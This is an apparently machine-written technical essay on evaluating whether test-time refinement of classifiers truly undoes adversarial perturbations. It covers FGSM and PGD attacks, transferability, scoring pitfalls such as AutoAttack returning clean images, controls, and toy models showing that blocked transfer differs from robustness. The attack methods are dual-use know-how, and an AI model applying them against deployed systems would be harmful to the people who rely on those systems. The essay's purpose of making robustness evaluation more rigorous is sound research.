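# Whether test-time refinement undoes adversarial perturbations: attacking a model and testing its refined versions

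## The model, its refined version and the attack

Test-time refinement is computation that a trained model repeats on an input before it gives its final answer. The repeated step may clean the input, revise the network's internal state, adjust the weights or add another line of written reasoning. Some researchers hope that such steps also protect a model against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets them wrong. A common check is the transfer test, in which the experimenter crafts adversarial examples against the model with refinement switched off, runs them through the model with refinement switched on, and counts how many it now classifies correctly.

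### Adversarial examples and the budget ε

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each correctly classified image, they searched for the smallest change in pixel values that would change the network's label. They found one for every sample they tried, usually too faint to see. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

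Anyone can fool a classifier by replacing the whole picture, so experimenters cap the change at a perturbation budget, ε. If x is the original input and δ is the perturbation, the usual rule is that no pixel may change by more than ε, or ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified this rule by noting that images stored at eight bits per pixel lose any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Budgets today are somewhat larger, and 8/255 is common on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Some experiments cap the Euclidean length of δ instead.

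Goodfellow and colleagues also explained how changes this small can matter. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of its n pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker can raise each value that has a positive weight by ε and lower each value that has a negative weight by ε. This increases the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight, so the same ε has a larger effect when the image has more values. A 28 by 28 image of a digit has 784 values and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528, so if m is equal for both, the same ε changes the colour image's score 192 times as much.

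### Two ways to find one

Both of the standard attacks use the gradient of the loss. The loss L measures how badly the model's output fits the true label y, and its gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives for each pixel the direction in which the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel by the whole budget in that direction, once:

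x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a single-step attack with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99.9% for a shallow classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network. This budget is large, but people can still read the perturbed digits easily. For logistic regression, which is a linear model, the single step is the most damaging perturbation the budget allows. In a deep network, the loss surface is curved, so a straight step can miss the worst point.

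Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the bending by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x_t), y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel changed by more than ε back to the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated an attack as maximising the loss over all perturbations within the budget, and tested how well PGD does this. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They could not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss.

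Those runs ended far apart, about as far apart as random points within the budget are. A single image therefore has many distinct adversarial examples around it, and an attack returns one of them.

Accuracy under attack is always an optimistic estimate of robustness, because no practical attack is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) stress in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

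### The unrefined and the refined model

f_0 is the model's answer with no refinement steps, and f_k is the same model's answer after k steps. Designs differ in what a step changes. In their survey, Croce and colleagues divide image-classification defences of this type into those that purify the input and those that adapt the model, and give examples of both.

In a defence by Yoon and colleagues (2021), a generative model alters the input image over several iterations and then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Here f_0 is that classifier applied to the raw image.

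Chen and colleagues (2021) add offsets to the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next, and leave the image and weights unchanged. They assume that an adversarial input pushes activations away from their normal pattern, so they use gradient steps to find offsets that let a compressed copy of the activations match the activations more closely. When every offset is zero, the network is f_0.

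Other methods adapt the network's weights, or the running averages it uses to rescale its activations, to the test images. For these methods, f_0 uses the values from training.

A language model can refine its answer by writing out its reasoning. Given an arithmetic problem, it can answer immediately (f_0) or write k lines of working before answering (f_k). The weights stay fixed, but the growing text changes what the model computes next.

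In all of these designs f_k is a classifier in its own right. It takes the same x and returns a label, and its loss rises and falls with the pixels in its own way. For a purifier g that runs for k steps, f_k(x) = f_0(g(x)), so the gradient of f_k's loss depends on how g responds to each pixel as well as on the classifier behind it. (Language models take discrete words, so attacks on them often need other search methods, but they too have inputs on which f_0 and f_k disagree.)

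### Why attacks carry over from one model to another

An adversarial example crafted against one model, the source, often fools a different model, the target. Szegedy and colleagues first reported this effect, called transferability, in deep networks. They split the MNIST training set of handwritten digits in half, then trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half and a third network on the other. Examples crafted against one of the first two networks fooled the other 26.2% of the time and the third network 5.9% of the time. These perturbations were just large enough to fool the source. When they were enlarged from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, compared with less than 3% for random noise of that size.

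Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) had already exploited the effect earlier in 2013 to evade detectors of malicious PDF files, in work posted later as *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. An attacker without full knowledge of a detector trained a stand-in on only 100 files, labelled by querying the detector, and attacked the stand-in. The resulting files evaded the real detector almost as often as files crafted with full knowledge of it. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, then measured transfer between different kinds of model. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the examples crafted against logistic regression. The deep network was the most robust, with an error rate between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which model the examples were crafted against. The highest rate came from examples crafted against a deep network.

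Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to the near-linear behaviour of many models. They argued that a perturbation works if it points roughly in the direction that raises the target's loss, and that models trained on the same task learn similar directions. As evidence, they reported that when a deep network and a shallow linear classifier both misread an adversarial digit, the shallow one chose the deep network's wrong label 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed a compatible explanation based on the data. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), they suggested that datasets contain "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the label but that a small perturbation can alter. Models of any architecture would learn these same patterns.

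Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the idea of a shared direction into a formula. Assume that the perturbation is small enough for the loss to change in a straight line, and let ε limit its Euclidean length. The best attack on the source then spends the whole budget along the source's gradient. The damage to the target is

increase in target loss ≈ ε · ‖∇ₓL_target‖ · cos θ

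where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attacker with full access to the target would follow its own gradient and get the same expression with cos θ = 1. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the possible damage that survives the transfer. At a cosine of 0.3, a transferred attack does 30% of what a direct one could do, to this approximation.

In practice the fraction varies a lot, and a stronger attack on the source can transfer worse. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tried the results on others at a budget of 16/255:

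| Attack crafted on ResNet-50 | Fools ResNet-50 | Fools VGG-16 (convolutional) | Fools ViT (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| FGSM repeated in 10 small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| The same with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |

The ten-step attack, essentially PGD, fools the model it was computed on nearly every time, but it transfers to other models less well than the single-step attack. Adding momentum, which averages the direction over successive steps, restores the lost transferability. An experimenter who picks the attack with the highest success rate against f_0 may therefore pick one that transfers badly.

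### When source and target share their weights

Separately trained networks differ in their starting weights and often in their architecture and data too. A fine-tuned model is more similar to its public base model because its training starts from that model's weights. Attacks crafted on the base model still work well after this extra training. In speech recognition, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) found in *TransferBreaker* that perturbations crafted on public base models raised the average word error rate of privately fine-tuned versions from 16.4 to 92.6.

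The pair f_0 and f_k is even more closely related. The two share the same training, and if refinement changes the weights, it starts from those of f_0. This makes a failed transfer easier to explain. If an attack on f_0 fails on f_k, the refinement steps are responsible, apart from chance in models that use randomness, whereas many differences could explain why an attack on ResNet-50 fails on a transformer.

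Adversarial examples for f_0 may not be adversarial for f_k, even though the two share the same weights. The formula of Demontis and colleagues supports treating them as interchangeable only at k = 0, where source and target coincide and the cosine is exactly 1. Its gradients are taken through the whole computation from pixels to loss, which for f_k includes the refinement steps. A single mild step would probably leave the two gradients close together. After forty steps, or after a generative model has redrawn the image, they may have little in common, and the straight-line approximation may also become poor. Shared weights don't guarantee either outcome, so the alignment needs to be measured.

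### What the attacker knows

Security researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. Biggio and colleagues distinguished perfect from limited knowledge of a classifier, and later work usually calls these cases white-box and black-box. The same model's accuracy can differ greatly between the two. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack kept 64% accuracy against examples transferred from other models, but 46% against the strongest attack on the network itself.

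Refinement is one more thing an attacker may or may not know about. An attacker unaware of it computes gradients only on f_0. An attacker who knows about it can attack f_k directly by including the refinement steps in the optimisation. This takes more compute, and it can stall if the steps cause gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless while the adversarial examples remain. Throughout their evaluation, Croce and colleagues assume an attacker who knows about the refinement and has access to the classifier's weights and any auxiliary model. Nafez and colleagues add an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows the defence procedure but lacks the private weights, and so builds a stand-in model with the same procedure.

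The transfer test simulates an unusual attacker, one who has every weight of f_0 but does not account for the refinement steps. This could happen if a company publishes a model and privately runs it with refinement. But an attacker who has the weights can often find out about the refinement too, and a worst-case evaluation has to allow for that.

Suppose an attacker crafts a perturbation δ for an image x, and f_0 misclassifies x + δ but f_k classifies it correctly. The refinement steps may have removed the effect of δ and left f_k correct everywhere within the budget. Or f_k may still fail at x + δ′, where δ′ is another perturbation of the same size that the attacker had no reason to try because they were following the gradients of f_0. The correct answer at x + δ does not tell us which is the case.

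## How the transfer test is run and scored

A transfer test attacks f_0 on a set of labelled inputs, stores the perturbed inputs, runs f_k on the stored copies, and compares the predictions of f_k with those of f_0. The test takes little compute because the attack never passes through the refinement steps. Croce and colleagues surveyed nine defences and found that a refined prediction took between 2 and 518 times as long as an unrefined one. A 100-step attack on f_k requires that extra time at every step, while a transfer test requires it once per image.

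Tests commonly use 1,000 images. At an accuracy of about 66%, this gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a gain of one or two points is weak evidence. The stored adversarial images also have to be exactly what the attack produced. Saving them as JPEGs, for example, would smooth away part of the perturbation before f_k processed them.

If refinement adapts the weights, the answer for one image can depend on earlier images or others in its batch. The experimenter then has to fix the order of the images and decide how many to attack. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a test that attacks every image in the stream. The perturbations were crafted in advance on an independent model instead of f_0, and the paper limits its claims about robustness to transferred attacks.

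### Transfer accuracy and recovery rate

Take an invented count of 1,000 images. f_0 classifies 900 of them correctly when they are clean, and the attack fools it on 850 of those. f_k then gives these answers on the perturbed copies:

| Result for f_0 | Images | f_k correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right when clean, wrong under attack | 850 | 600 |
| Right when clean, right under attack | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong when clean | 100 | 20 |
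| All images | 1,000 | 660 |

Transfer accuracy is the share of all inputs that f_k classifies correctly, here 660 of 1,000, or 66%. The recovery rate is the same share among only the inputs on which the attack fooled f_0, here 600 of 850, or 70.6%.

The two scores are close here because the attack nearly always worked. Suppose instead that a weak attack fools f_0 on only 100 of the 900 images. If f_k correctly classifies 30 of those 100, 780 of the other 800, and 20 of the 100 that f_0 had wrong from the start, transfer accuracy is 83% and the recovery rate is 30%. Without refinement, f_0 scores 80% under the same attack, so refinement adds only 3 percentage points.

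The recovery rate can also mislead, because it leaves out images that f_0 classified correctly under attack but f_k misclassified, such as the 10 failures in the second row of the table. A refinement method can therefore have a high recovery rate while also introducing new errors.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, scored transfer between separately trained networks in both ways. They attacked one copy of Inception v3, an image classifier, and tested a second copy that had started from different random weights:

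| Attack on the first copy | Second copy's error on examples that fooled the first | Second copy's error on all examples |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 56% | 52% |
| Repeated small steps | 46% | 51% |
| Repeated small steps towards the least likely label | 13% | 32% |

Subtracting the middle column from 100% gives a recovery rate, and subtracting the right-hand column from 100% gives a transfer accuracy. FGSM transfers ten points better than the repeated attack when scored by recovery rate, but the two are almost level when scored by transfer accuracy. The right-hand column also includes mistakes unrelated to the attack. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean ImageNet photographs, which could account for most of the 32% in the last row.

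Even the recovery rate counts some of f_k's ordinary mistakes as effects of the attack, since f_k may misclassify a clean image that f_0 gets right. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, keep only the inputs that every system in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack. If f_k misclassifies 60 of the 850 images both with and without the attack, this rule excludes them and the recovery rate rises to 600 of 790, or 75.9%.

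The success rate of a transferred attack is also divided by that of a direct attack on the same target. If a transferred attack fools the target f_k on 20% of images and a direct attack fools it on 40%, the score is 0.5. This distinguishes a target that resists attacks in general from one that resists only the transferred attack. The main test uses a budget of 4/255 because the more common 16/255 can damage the image enough to lower any model's accuracy, even if the models share no weakness.

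### An upper bound on worst-case accuracy

Transfer accuracy can overstate f_k's worst-case accuracy but cannot understate it. Let B(x) be the set of all inputs within ε of x, let x_adv be the transferred input, and let 1[·] equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Since x_adv belongs to B(x), for every input x with label y,

min over x′ in B(x) of 1[f_k(x′) = y] ≤ 1[f_k(x_adv) = y]

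Averaging both sides over the inputs gives

worst-case accuracy of f_k ≤ transfer accuracy.

The proof does not depend on how the attacker found x_adv, so it holds for any attack within the budget. It also does not limit how far worst-case accuracy can fall below transfer accuracy. With a transfer accuracy of 66%, the worst-case accuracy on those 1,000 images could be anything from 0% to 66%. Nafez and colleagues found such a gap in speech recognition. They fine-tuned models to resist perturbations crafted on the public base model, which largely stopped those perturbations from transferring but gave only limited protection against attackers who knew about the defence.

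The recovery rate is not an upper bound on accuracy over all inputs, because it excludes most inputs when the attack is weak. The recovery rate was 30% in the weak-attack example, but f_k's worst-case accuracy over the 1,000 images could be much higher.

Every attack gives an upper bound, so an experimenter can run several and report the lowest. Counting f_k as correct on an image only if it withstands every attack gives a tighter bound. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

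Whether refinement appears to help can depend on how the results of several attacks are combined. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) ran nine attacks on SODEF, a method by Kang and colleagues (2021) that adds a layer governed by a differential equation, intended to return disturbed activations towards a stable state. On one CIFAR-10 network, the most damaging single attack left SODEF with 52.9% accuracy, compared with 51.0% for the network without it. When an image counted as correct only if it was classified correctly under all nine attacks, SODEF's accuracy fell to 50.7%, slightly below that of the unrefined network.

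### Varying the number of steps on both sides

The ordinary transfer test crafts attacks at 0 steps and tests them at k. An experimenter can also craft them at j steps, for several values of j, and test each set at several values of k. The accuracies then form a table. This one uses invented figures, with the 66% from the earlier count in its top right corner:

| Attack crafted at | Tested at 0 steps | Tested at 5 steps | Tested at 20 steps |
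|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 5% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 steps | 41% | 12% | 33% |
| 20 steps | 52% | 30% | 17% |

The top row is the ordinary transfer test. The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows direct attacks, where the attacked model is also the tested model. Each column contains three upper bounds on one model's worst-case accuracy, and the lowest is the most informative. For the model with 20 steps, the lowest bound is 17%.

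The full table shows that the model is still easy to fool after refinement, though with different perturbations. Someone who measured only the top row would conclude that refinement removes most adversarial perturbations. The top row would have been a fair guide if the diagonal had risen to about 60% under attacks that were working properly.

Filling in the lower rows takes a lot of compute, but a partial table can still help. For example, Croce and colleagues crafted attacks on one defence at 0 and at 5 refinement steps, then tested both sets at 20 steps.

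### When the attack returns clean images

AutoAttack is a standard program for measuring robustness, and many researchers have used it to make examples for transfer tests. It runs four attacks in turn. The first two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. The third searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth tries random changes without using gradients.

The program starts with a copy of the clean images and replaces an image only when an attack succeeds on it. If f_0 misclassifies the clean image, or if all four attacks fail, the program returns the clean image. This does not affect f_0's own score, which depends only on how many images the attacks succeed on. But in a transfer test, the experimenter ends up running f_k on some unperturbed images. Croce and colleagues identified this error in published evaluations of test-time defences.

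The error is largest when f_0 is robust. An attack on an ordinary network succeeds nearly every time, so few clean images remain in the set. If f_0 was trained on adversarial examples and keeps 54% accuracy under attack, more than half of the "adversarial" set is clean.

These clean images also bias the comparison in favour of refinement. When the attack fooled f_0, f_k can gain by restoring the correct label. But when the attack narrowly failed, f_k might turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and the test would miss this because it replaces the perturbed image with a clean copy.

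Croce and colleagues repeated two evaluations on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, first with AutoAttack's default output and then with APGD set to return the perturbation with the highest loss, even if it had not fooled f_0:

| Refinement method | f_0 under direct attack | f_k, AutoAttack transfer | f_k, APGD transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| Mao and colleagues (2021) | 59.4% | 67.0% | 63.9% |

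SODEF's gain of 7 points became a loss of 1.7 points. With 1,000 images, a loss that small could be due to chance, but the gain had clearly disappeared. The pattern was the same when perturbations were limited by their Euclidean length. The unrefined network scored 59.1%, while SODEF scored 66.8% under AutoAttack transfer and 58.2% under APGD transfer.

The clean images may not explain the whole change, because the APGD test also used three loss functions and counted SODEF as wrong if any of the three resulting images fooled it. In the survey's test of a different defence, changing only which images APGD returned lowered transfer accuracy from 69.2% to 65.9%. This suggests that clean images alone can inflate a score by about three points.

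The method of Mao and colleagues adjusts an image in 40 steps, using a contrastive loss that compares altered versions of it with one another and with other images. A warning sign in their original results was that accuracy was higher under AutoAttack transfer (67.79%) than under a single attack by Carlini and Wagner (63.83%), although AutoAttack combines several attacks with many restarts. In the repeated evaluation, the apparent gain over f_0 shrank from 7.6 points to 4.5. The remaining 4.5 points cannot be attributed to clean images, but they were still measured with attacks that ignored the refinement.

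Kulkarni and Weng found the same problem with SODEF on another network. AutoAttack reduced the unrefined network's accuracy to 56.2%, while APGD with a single loss function reduced it to 58.8%. After transfer to SODEF, APGD was the stronger attack, with accuracy at 57.8% compared with 63.8% under AutoAttack.

An experimenter can catch this error by measuring the stored perturbations. If any of them is zero, the set contains clean images.

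### Why the attack should keep raising the loss

The attack may stop too early even if it changes every image. Let m_0 be f_0's score for the most likely wrong label minus its score for the correct one, so f_0 is wrong when m_0 is positive. An attack that stops at the first error leaves m_0 just above zero.

Refinement changes this margin by d, so m_k = m_0 + d. If m_0 is 0.1, a change of −0.2 is enough to restore the correct label. If the attack continues until m_0 is 5, the same change leaves the label wrong. A high recovery rate against an attack that stopped early may therefore reflect only a slight shift in the model's output.

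Kurakin and colleagues observed a related effect when they doubled the perturbation budget from 8 to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The number of examples that fooled the source model rose by less than 1%, because the attacks already fooled it on almost every example they could, but the number that also fooled the target rose by more than 20%.

The model's confidence is a poor measure of how far an attack has gone. A classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each label, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Once one score is far above the others, its probability rounds to 1 and stays there even if the score keeps rising. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) crafted examples on VGG-16 and tested them on ResNet-50. Confidence reached 100% almost at once, but transfer kept improving as the attack pushed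 the logits higher. They set no limit on the size of the perturbation, so larger changes to the image probably account for part of the improvement.

More attack steps do not always raise the success rate. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) tested attacks meant to make a second network choose a particular wrong label. One attack's success rate rose from 1.4% at 10 steps to 5.7% at 100, then stayed near 6% up to 400. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) reports that going from 10 to 50 steps raised success on undefended networks by an average of 6.9%. On defended networks, success with one of the attacks first rose and then fell. The paper attributes the fall to overfitting, meaning that the perturbation had become too specific to the network used to compute it.

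Perturbations that overfit to f_0 would also make a refined model look more robust than it is, so it makes sense to save them at several points during the attack, repeat it with different loss functions, and score f_k on the worst result for each image.

### Controls

The most basic control is to run f_k on the clean inputs. Suppose it classifies 820 of the 1,000 clean images correctly and 660 of the perturbed ones. The attack then lowered its accuracy by 16 points, not the full 34 by which it falls short of 100%. Refinement can also reduce accuracy on clean images, which would affect users even when there is no attack. Kulkarni and Weng tested three existing defences on three CIFAR-10 networks and found that clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.2 points.

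Random noise of equal size shows whether the direction of the perturbation still matters to f_k. The simplest version moves every pixel up or down by the full budget at random:

x_noise = x + ε · sign(z)

where z is a fresh draw from a normal distribution for each pixel. If f_k scores 66% on the transferred examples and 67% on noise, the perturbation has about the same effect on it as noise. If it scores 80% on noise, the attack's direction still does damage after refinement. f_0 should process the same noise too, since it may already cope well with changes that have no particular direction.

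A sham refinement tests whether the method works for the reason its designers propose. Kulkarni and Weng's defence runs the network twice. The first pass predicts the label, and the second switches off the units in one layer that matter little for that label. When they instead chose at random which units to keep active, accuracy under the combined attacks was 56.15%, almost the same as the unrefined network's 56.12%. Choosing the units by importance gave 57.46% or 57.88%, depending on how they measured importance. The gain therefore did not come from the second pass alone.

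Some refinement methods add random noise or draw random samples, so f_k can give different answers to the same input and one run is not enough. Croce and colleagues tested one such defence repeatedly on 1,000 images and found that its transfer accuracy varied by at most about a third of a percentage point. They also suggest fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random draws, to see how much of a method's benefit comes from randomness rather than from the refinement steps.

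Average accuracy can stay stable across runs while the answers on individual images change. If f_k classifies a perturbed image correctly in 70% of runs, an attacker who can submit it five times has an 83% chance of at least one error, assuming the runs are independent. The experimenter should therefore record how often f_k gets each image right, as well as its average accuracy.

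## Why an attack can fail to transfer without being undone

The claim that refinement undoes an attack usually starts from three premises:

1. f_0 misclassifies the perturbed input x + δ.
2. f_k classifies x + δ correctly.
3. f_0 and f_k differ only in the refinement steps.

If all three are true, the refinement steps reversed this error. But the premises concern only the labels at a single point, so we can't tell from them how much of δ survives inside the model or whether another perturbation within ε would fool f_k.

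### Two refinements that block the same attack

Suppose an input has two values, x₁ and x₂, and f_0 returns the sign of the score 2x₁ − x₂. The input (0.4, 0) has a score of 0.8, and its correct label is plus. An attacker may change each value by up to ε = 0.3. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ both reduce the score, so the best attack is (−0.3, +0.3). It changes the input to (0.1, 0.3), which has a score of −0.1, so f_0 returns minus. Each unit of ε lowers the score by 3, so the attack works once ε exceeds 0.8/3, or about 0.267.

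Refinement A flips the sign of x₂ before f_0 processes the input. The score becomes 2x₁ + x₂, which is +0.5 at the attacked input, so the transferred attack fails. But an attacker who lowers x₁ and x₂ by 0.3 from their original values brings the score to −0.1 again. Refinement A changes only the direction in which the attacker must move x₂. The smallest successful ε is still 0.267, so the model is as easy to fool as before.

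Refinement B shrinks x₂ to a quarter of its value. The score becomes 2x₁ − x₂/4, which is +0.125 at the attacked input. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ is still the strongest attack, so no perturbation within 0.3 can push the score below +0.125 or change the label. The smallest successful ε rises to 0.8/2.25, or about 0.356. Removing x₂ entirely would raise it only to 0.4, because the attacker can still lower x₁.

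On this input a transfer test gives A and B the same perfect result, though only B corrects the weakness.

### Three meanings of "undone"

A claim that refinement undoes an attack can mean any of the following:

- **This label restored:** f_k(x + δ) = y.
- **This perturbation removed:** after refinement, the model's representation of x + δ is the same as its representation of x, or nearly so.
- **All perturbations within ε resisted:** f_k(x + δ′) = y for every δ′ within the budget.

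A transfer test measures only whether f_k restores the correct label. It does so if it removes the perturbation and classifies the clean input correctly, or if it resists all perturbations. But a model that removes one perturbation can still be fooled by another, and a model can resist every perturbation without completely removing any of them.

Refinement B shows resistance without removal, since it leaves the attack's change to x₁ intact. A refinement can also remove a perturbation and still be easy to attack. Suppose refinement C replaces both values with their average, much as a smoothing filter blends neighbouring pixels. The attack lowered one value and raised the other by the same amount, so the average stays the same. The clean and attacked inputs both become (0.2, 0.2), which removes the perturbation completely. But an attacker who lowers both values also lowers the average, and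 needs an ε of only 0.2 to succeed.

| Refinement | Score after the attack on f_0 | Lowest score within ε = 0.3 | Smallest successful ε | Share of the perturbation's length left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.267 | 100% |
| A: flip x₂ | +0.5 | −0.1 | 0.267 | 100% |
| B: shrink x₂ to a quarter | +0.125 | +0.125 | 0.356 | 73% |
| C: average the two values | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0% |

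Refinement C erases the attack completely and leaves the model easier to fool than it was with no refinement at all.

### Measuring what is left of the perturbation

An experimenter can check for removal by refining the clean input and the perturbed input side by side and recording the distance between them after each step j:

r_j = ‖h_j(x + δ) − h_j(x)‖ / ‖h_0(x + δ) − h_0(x)‖

Here h_j is the value, after j steps, of whatever the refinement works on, such as the image or a layer's activations. If r_j falls towards 0, refinement is removing the perturbation. If r_j stays near 1 while the label changes, something other than removing the perturbation restored the label.

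The refined attacked input must be compared with the refined clean input, because refinement changes clean inputs too. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) studied purifiers that add noise to an image and then use a generative model to remove it. Purification increased the average Euclidean distance between attacked CIFAR-10 images and their clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64. But it also moves clean images a long way, and most of the movement depends on its random noise. When Yuezhang and Wei held the noise fixed, a neighbourhood of radius 1.00 around a clean image shrank to a radius of 0.24.

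A purifier may shrink a perturbation considerably and still protect very few images. With fixed noise and a budget of 8/255, one purifier at a mild setting reduced small changes to 42% of their size, and accuracy under direct attack was 1.0%. Stronger settings reduced them to 23% and 20%, and accuracy was 23.7% and 35.3%. The classifier behind the purifier fails at perturbations far smaller than the budget, so the purifier has to shrink a full-budget perturbation below that level before many images become safe. Yuezhang and Wei predicted accuracy from the shrinkage and the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. For three purifiers they predicted 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and accuracy under direct attack was 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%.

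Yuezhang and Wei measured the shrinkage with random noise, but an attacker can look for directions that shrink less. This may be why two of the three predictions were too high, and they list uneven shrinkage as a possible reason. Their analysis suggests that the directions that shrink less lead towards another natural-looking image. The purifier largely preserves such changes, but strongly compresses changes that make an image look unlike a natural photograph. With each step, a larger share of the remaining difference is of the kind the purifier preserves, so the next step compresses it less.

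Wang and colleagues added random noise to images, purified them, and measured how each pixel shifted relative to the purified clean image. Relatively few pixels returned to their clean values. Many others shifted in one consistent direction whichever way the noise had pushed them, so the purifier had redirected the disturbance without undoing it.

The distance r_j can also fall simply because the refinement scales all the values down. Halving every value in the two-value example halves the distance between the clean and attacked inputs, but the score only goes from −0.1 to −0.05, so the label stays wrong. The scale of internal activations can drift from step to step, so for activations the experimenter should compare r_j with the typical distance between clean inputs that have different labels.

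### A moved decision boundary

Refinement A moves the decision boundary, so f_k is as sensitive as f_0, but to different perturbations. The decisive test is a new attack on f_k that includes the refinement steps, and the most informative result is the smallest ε at which it succeeds. If that ε is no higher than it was for f_0, refinement has corrected nothing, however high the transfer accuracy is.

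A moved boundary can block nearly all transfer in both directions. Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that had the same architecture but training designed to resist attack. These networks differ in their weights and not in refinement steps, but the logic is the same. At a budget of 4/255, PGD gave these success rates:

| Attack crafted on | Fools the ordinary network | Fools the robust network |
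|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 0.4% |
| Robust network | 5.6% | 32.2% |

The ordinary network is 94.4% accurate on adversarial examples crafted on the robust network, and 0% accurate under direct attack. Part of the gap arises because the attack often failed on the robust network itself, but it would still be wrong to conclude from the transferred examples alone that the ordinary network is robust.

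Correction and a moved boundary can also occur together. Croce and colleagues tested one purifier on photographs of house numbers, where f_0 had 10.5% accuracy under attack. The refined model reached 62.0% on transferred examples and 29.1% under direct attack. The direct attack erased 33 of the 51.5 points that refinement seemed to gain. The remaining gain may be real, or a stronger attack might erase it too.

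### An input close to the boundary

If the attack stops just past the decision boundary, almost any disturbance might restore the original label. To test for this, an experimenter can measure how far refinement moved the perturbed input, then make random changes of the same length to that input and run f_0 on the results. If random changes restore the label about as often as refinement does, the recovery is not evidence that refinement does more than random noise would. When refinement acts on activations or weights, the experimenter should make the random changes there instead.

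Random changes should rarely restore the label after a well-optimised attack. In an input with n values, a random change typically shifts the score by only 1/√n as much as a change of the same length along the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so that fraction is about 1/55, or under 2%. A random change can restore the label only if the attack ended within roughly that fraction of its length from the boundary, and even then about half of random changes push the score the wrong way.

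The theory in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) leads to the same expectation. It shows that adversarial examples near an image can occupy an exponentially small volume. In that case, a small, well-chosen change makes such an example harmless, but random noise is very unlikely to.

Yuezhang and Wei describe adversarial regions as large and continuous. For each of 1,000 images, they gradually turned a perturbation from a random direction towards the adversarial one, keeping its length constant. Accuracy dropped abruptly, falling from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the path at the average steepness. They concluded that the harmful directions form a cap around the adversarial direction, and that small random noise rarely moves a perturbation out of it.

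The two descriptions are compatible because the space has so many dimensions. Suppose a perturbation fools the model whenever its direction is within 60° of the worst one. That range is wide, but in 3,072 dimensions it contains fewer than one in 10¹⁶⁰ random directions. Random noise therefore almost never falls within it and, for the same reason, almost never cancels enough of an adversarial perturbation to move it out.

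Before attributing the failure to the boundary, the experimenter should also check the attack's margin in raw scores, since softmax confidence can make a strong attack look weak. Ozbulak and colleagues raised the scores of two wrong labels together. The winning label's confidence stayed near 0.6, which made the model look undecided, but its close competitor was the other wrong label, and the correct label scored far below both.

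A refinement can also exploit fragility with deliberate steps rather than random ones. Bibas (2024), in *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data*, describes a method that takes one gradient step for each possible label, meant to make that label more likely, and records the probability the classifier then gives it. The method predicts the label with the highest recorded probability. Bibas states that it leaves the perturbation in place.

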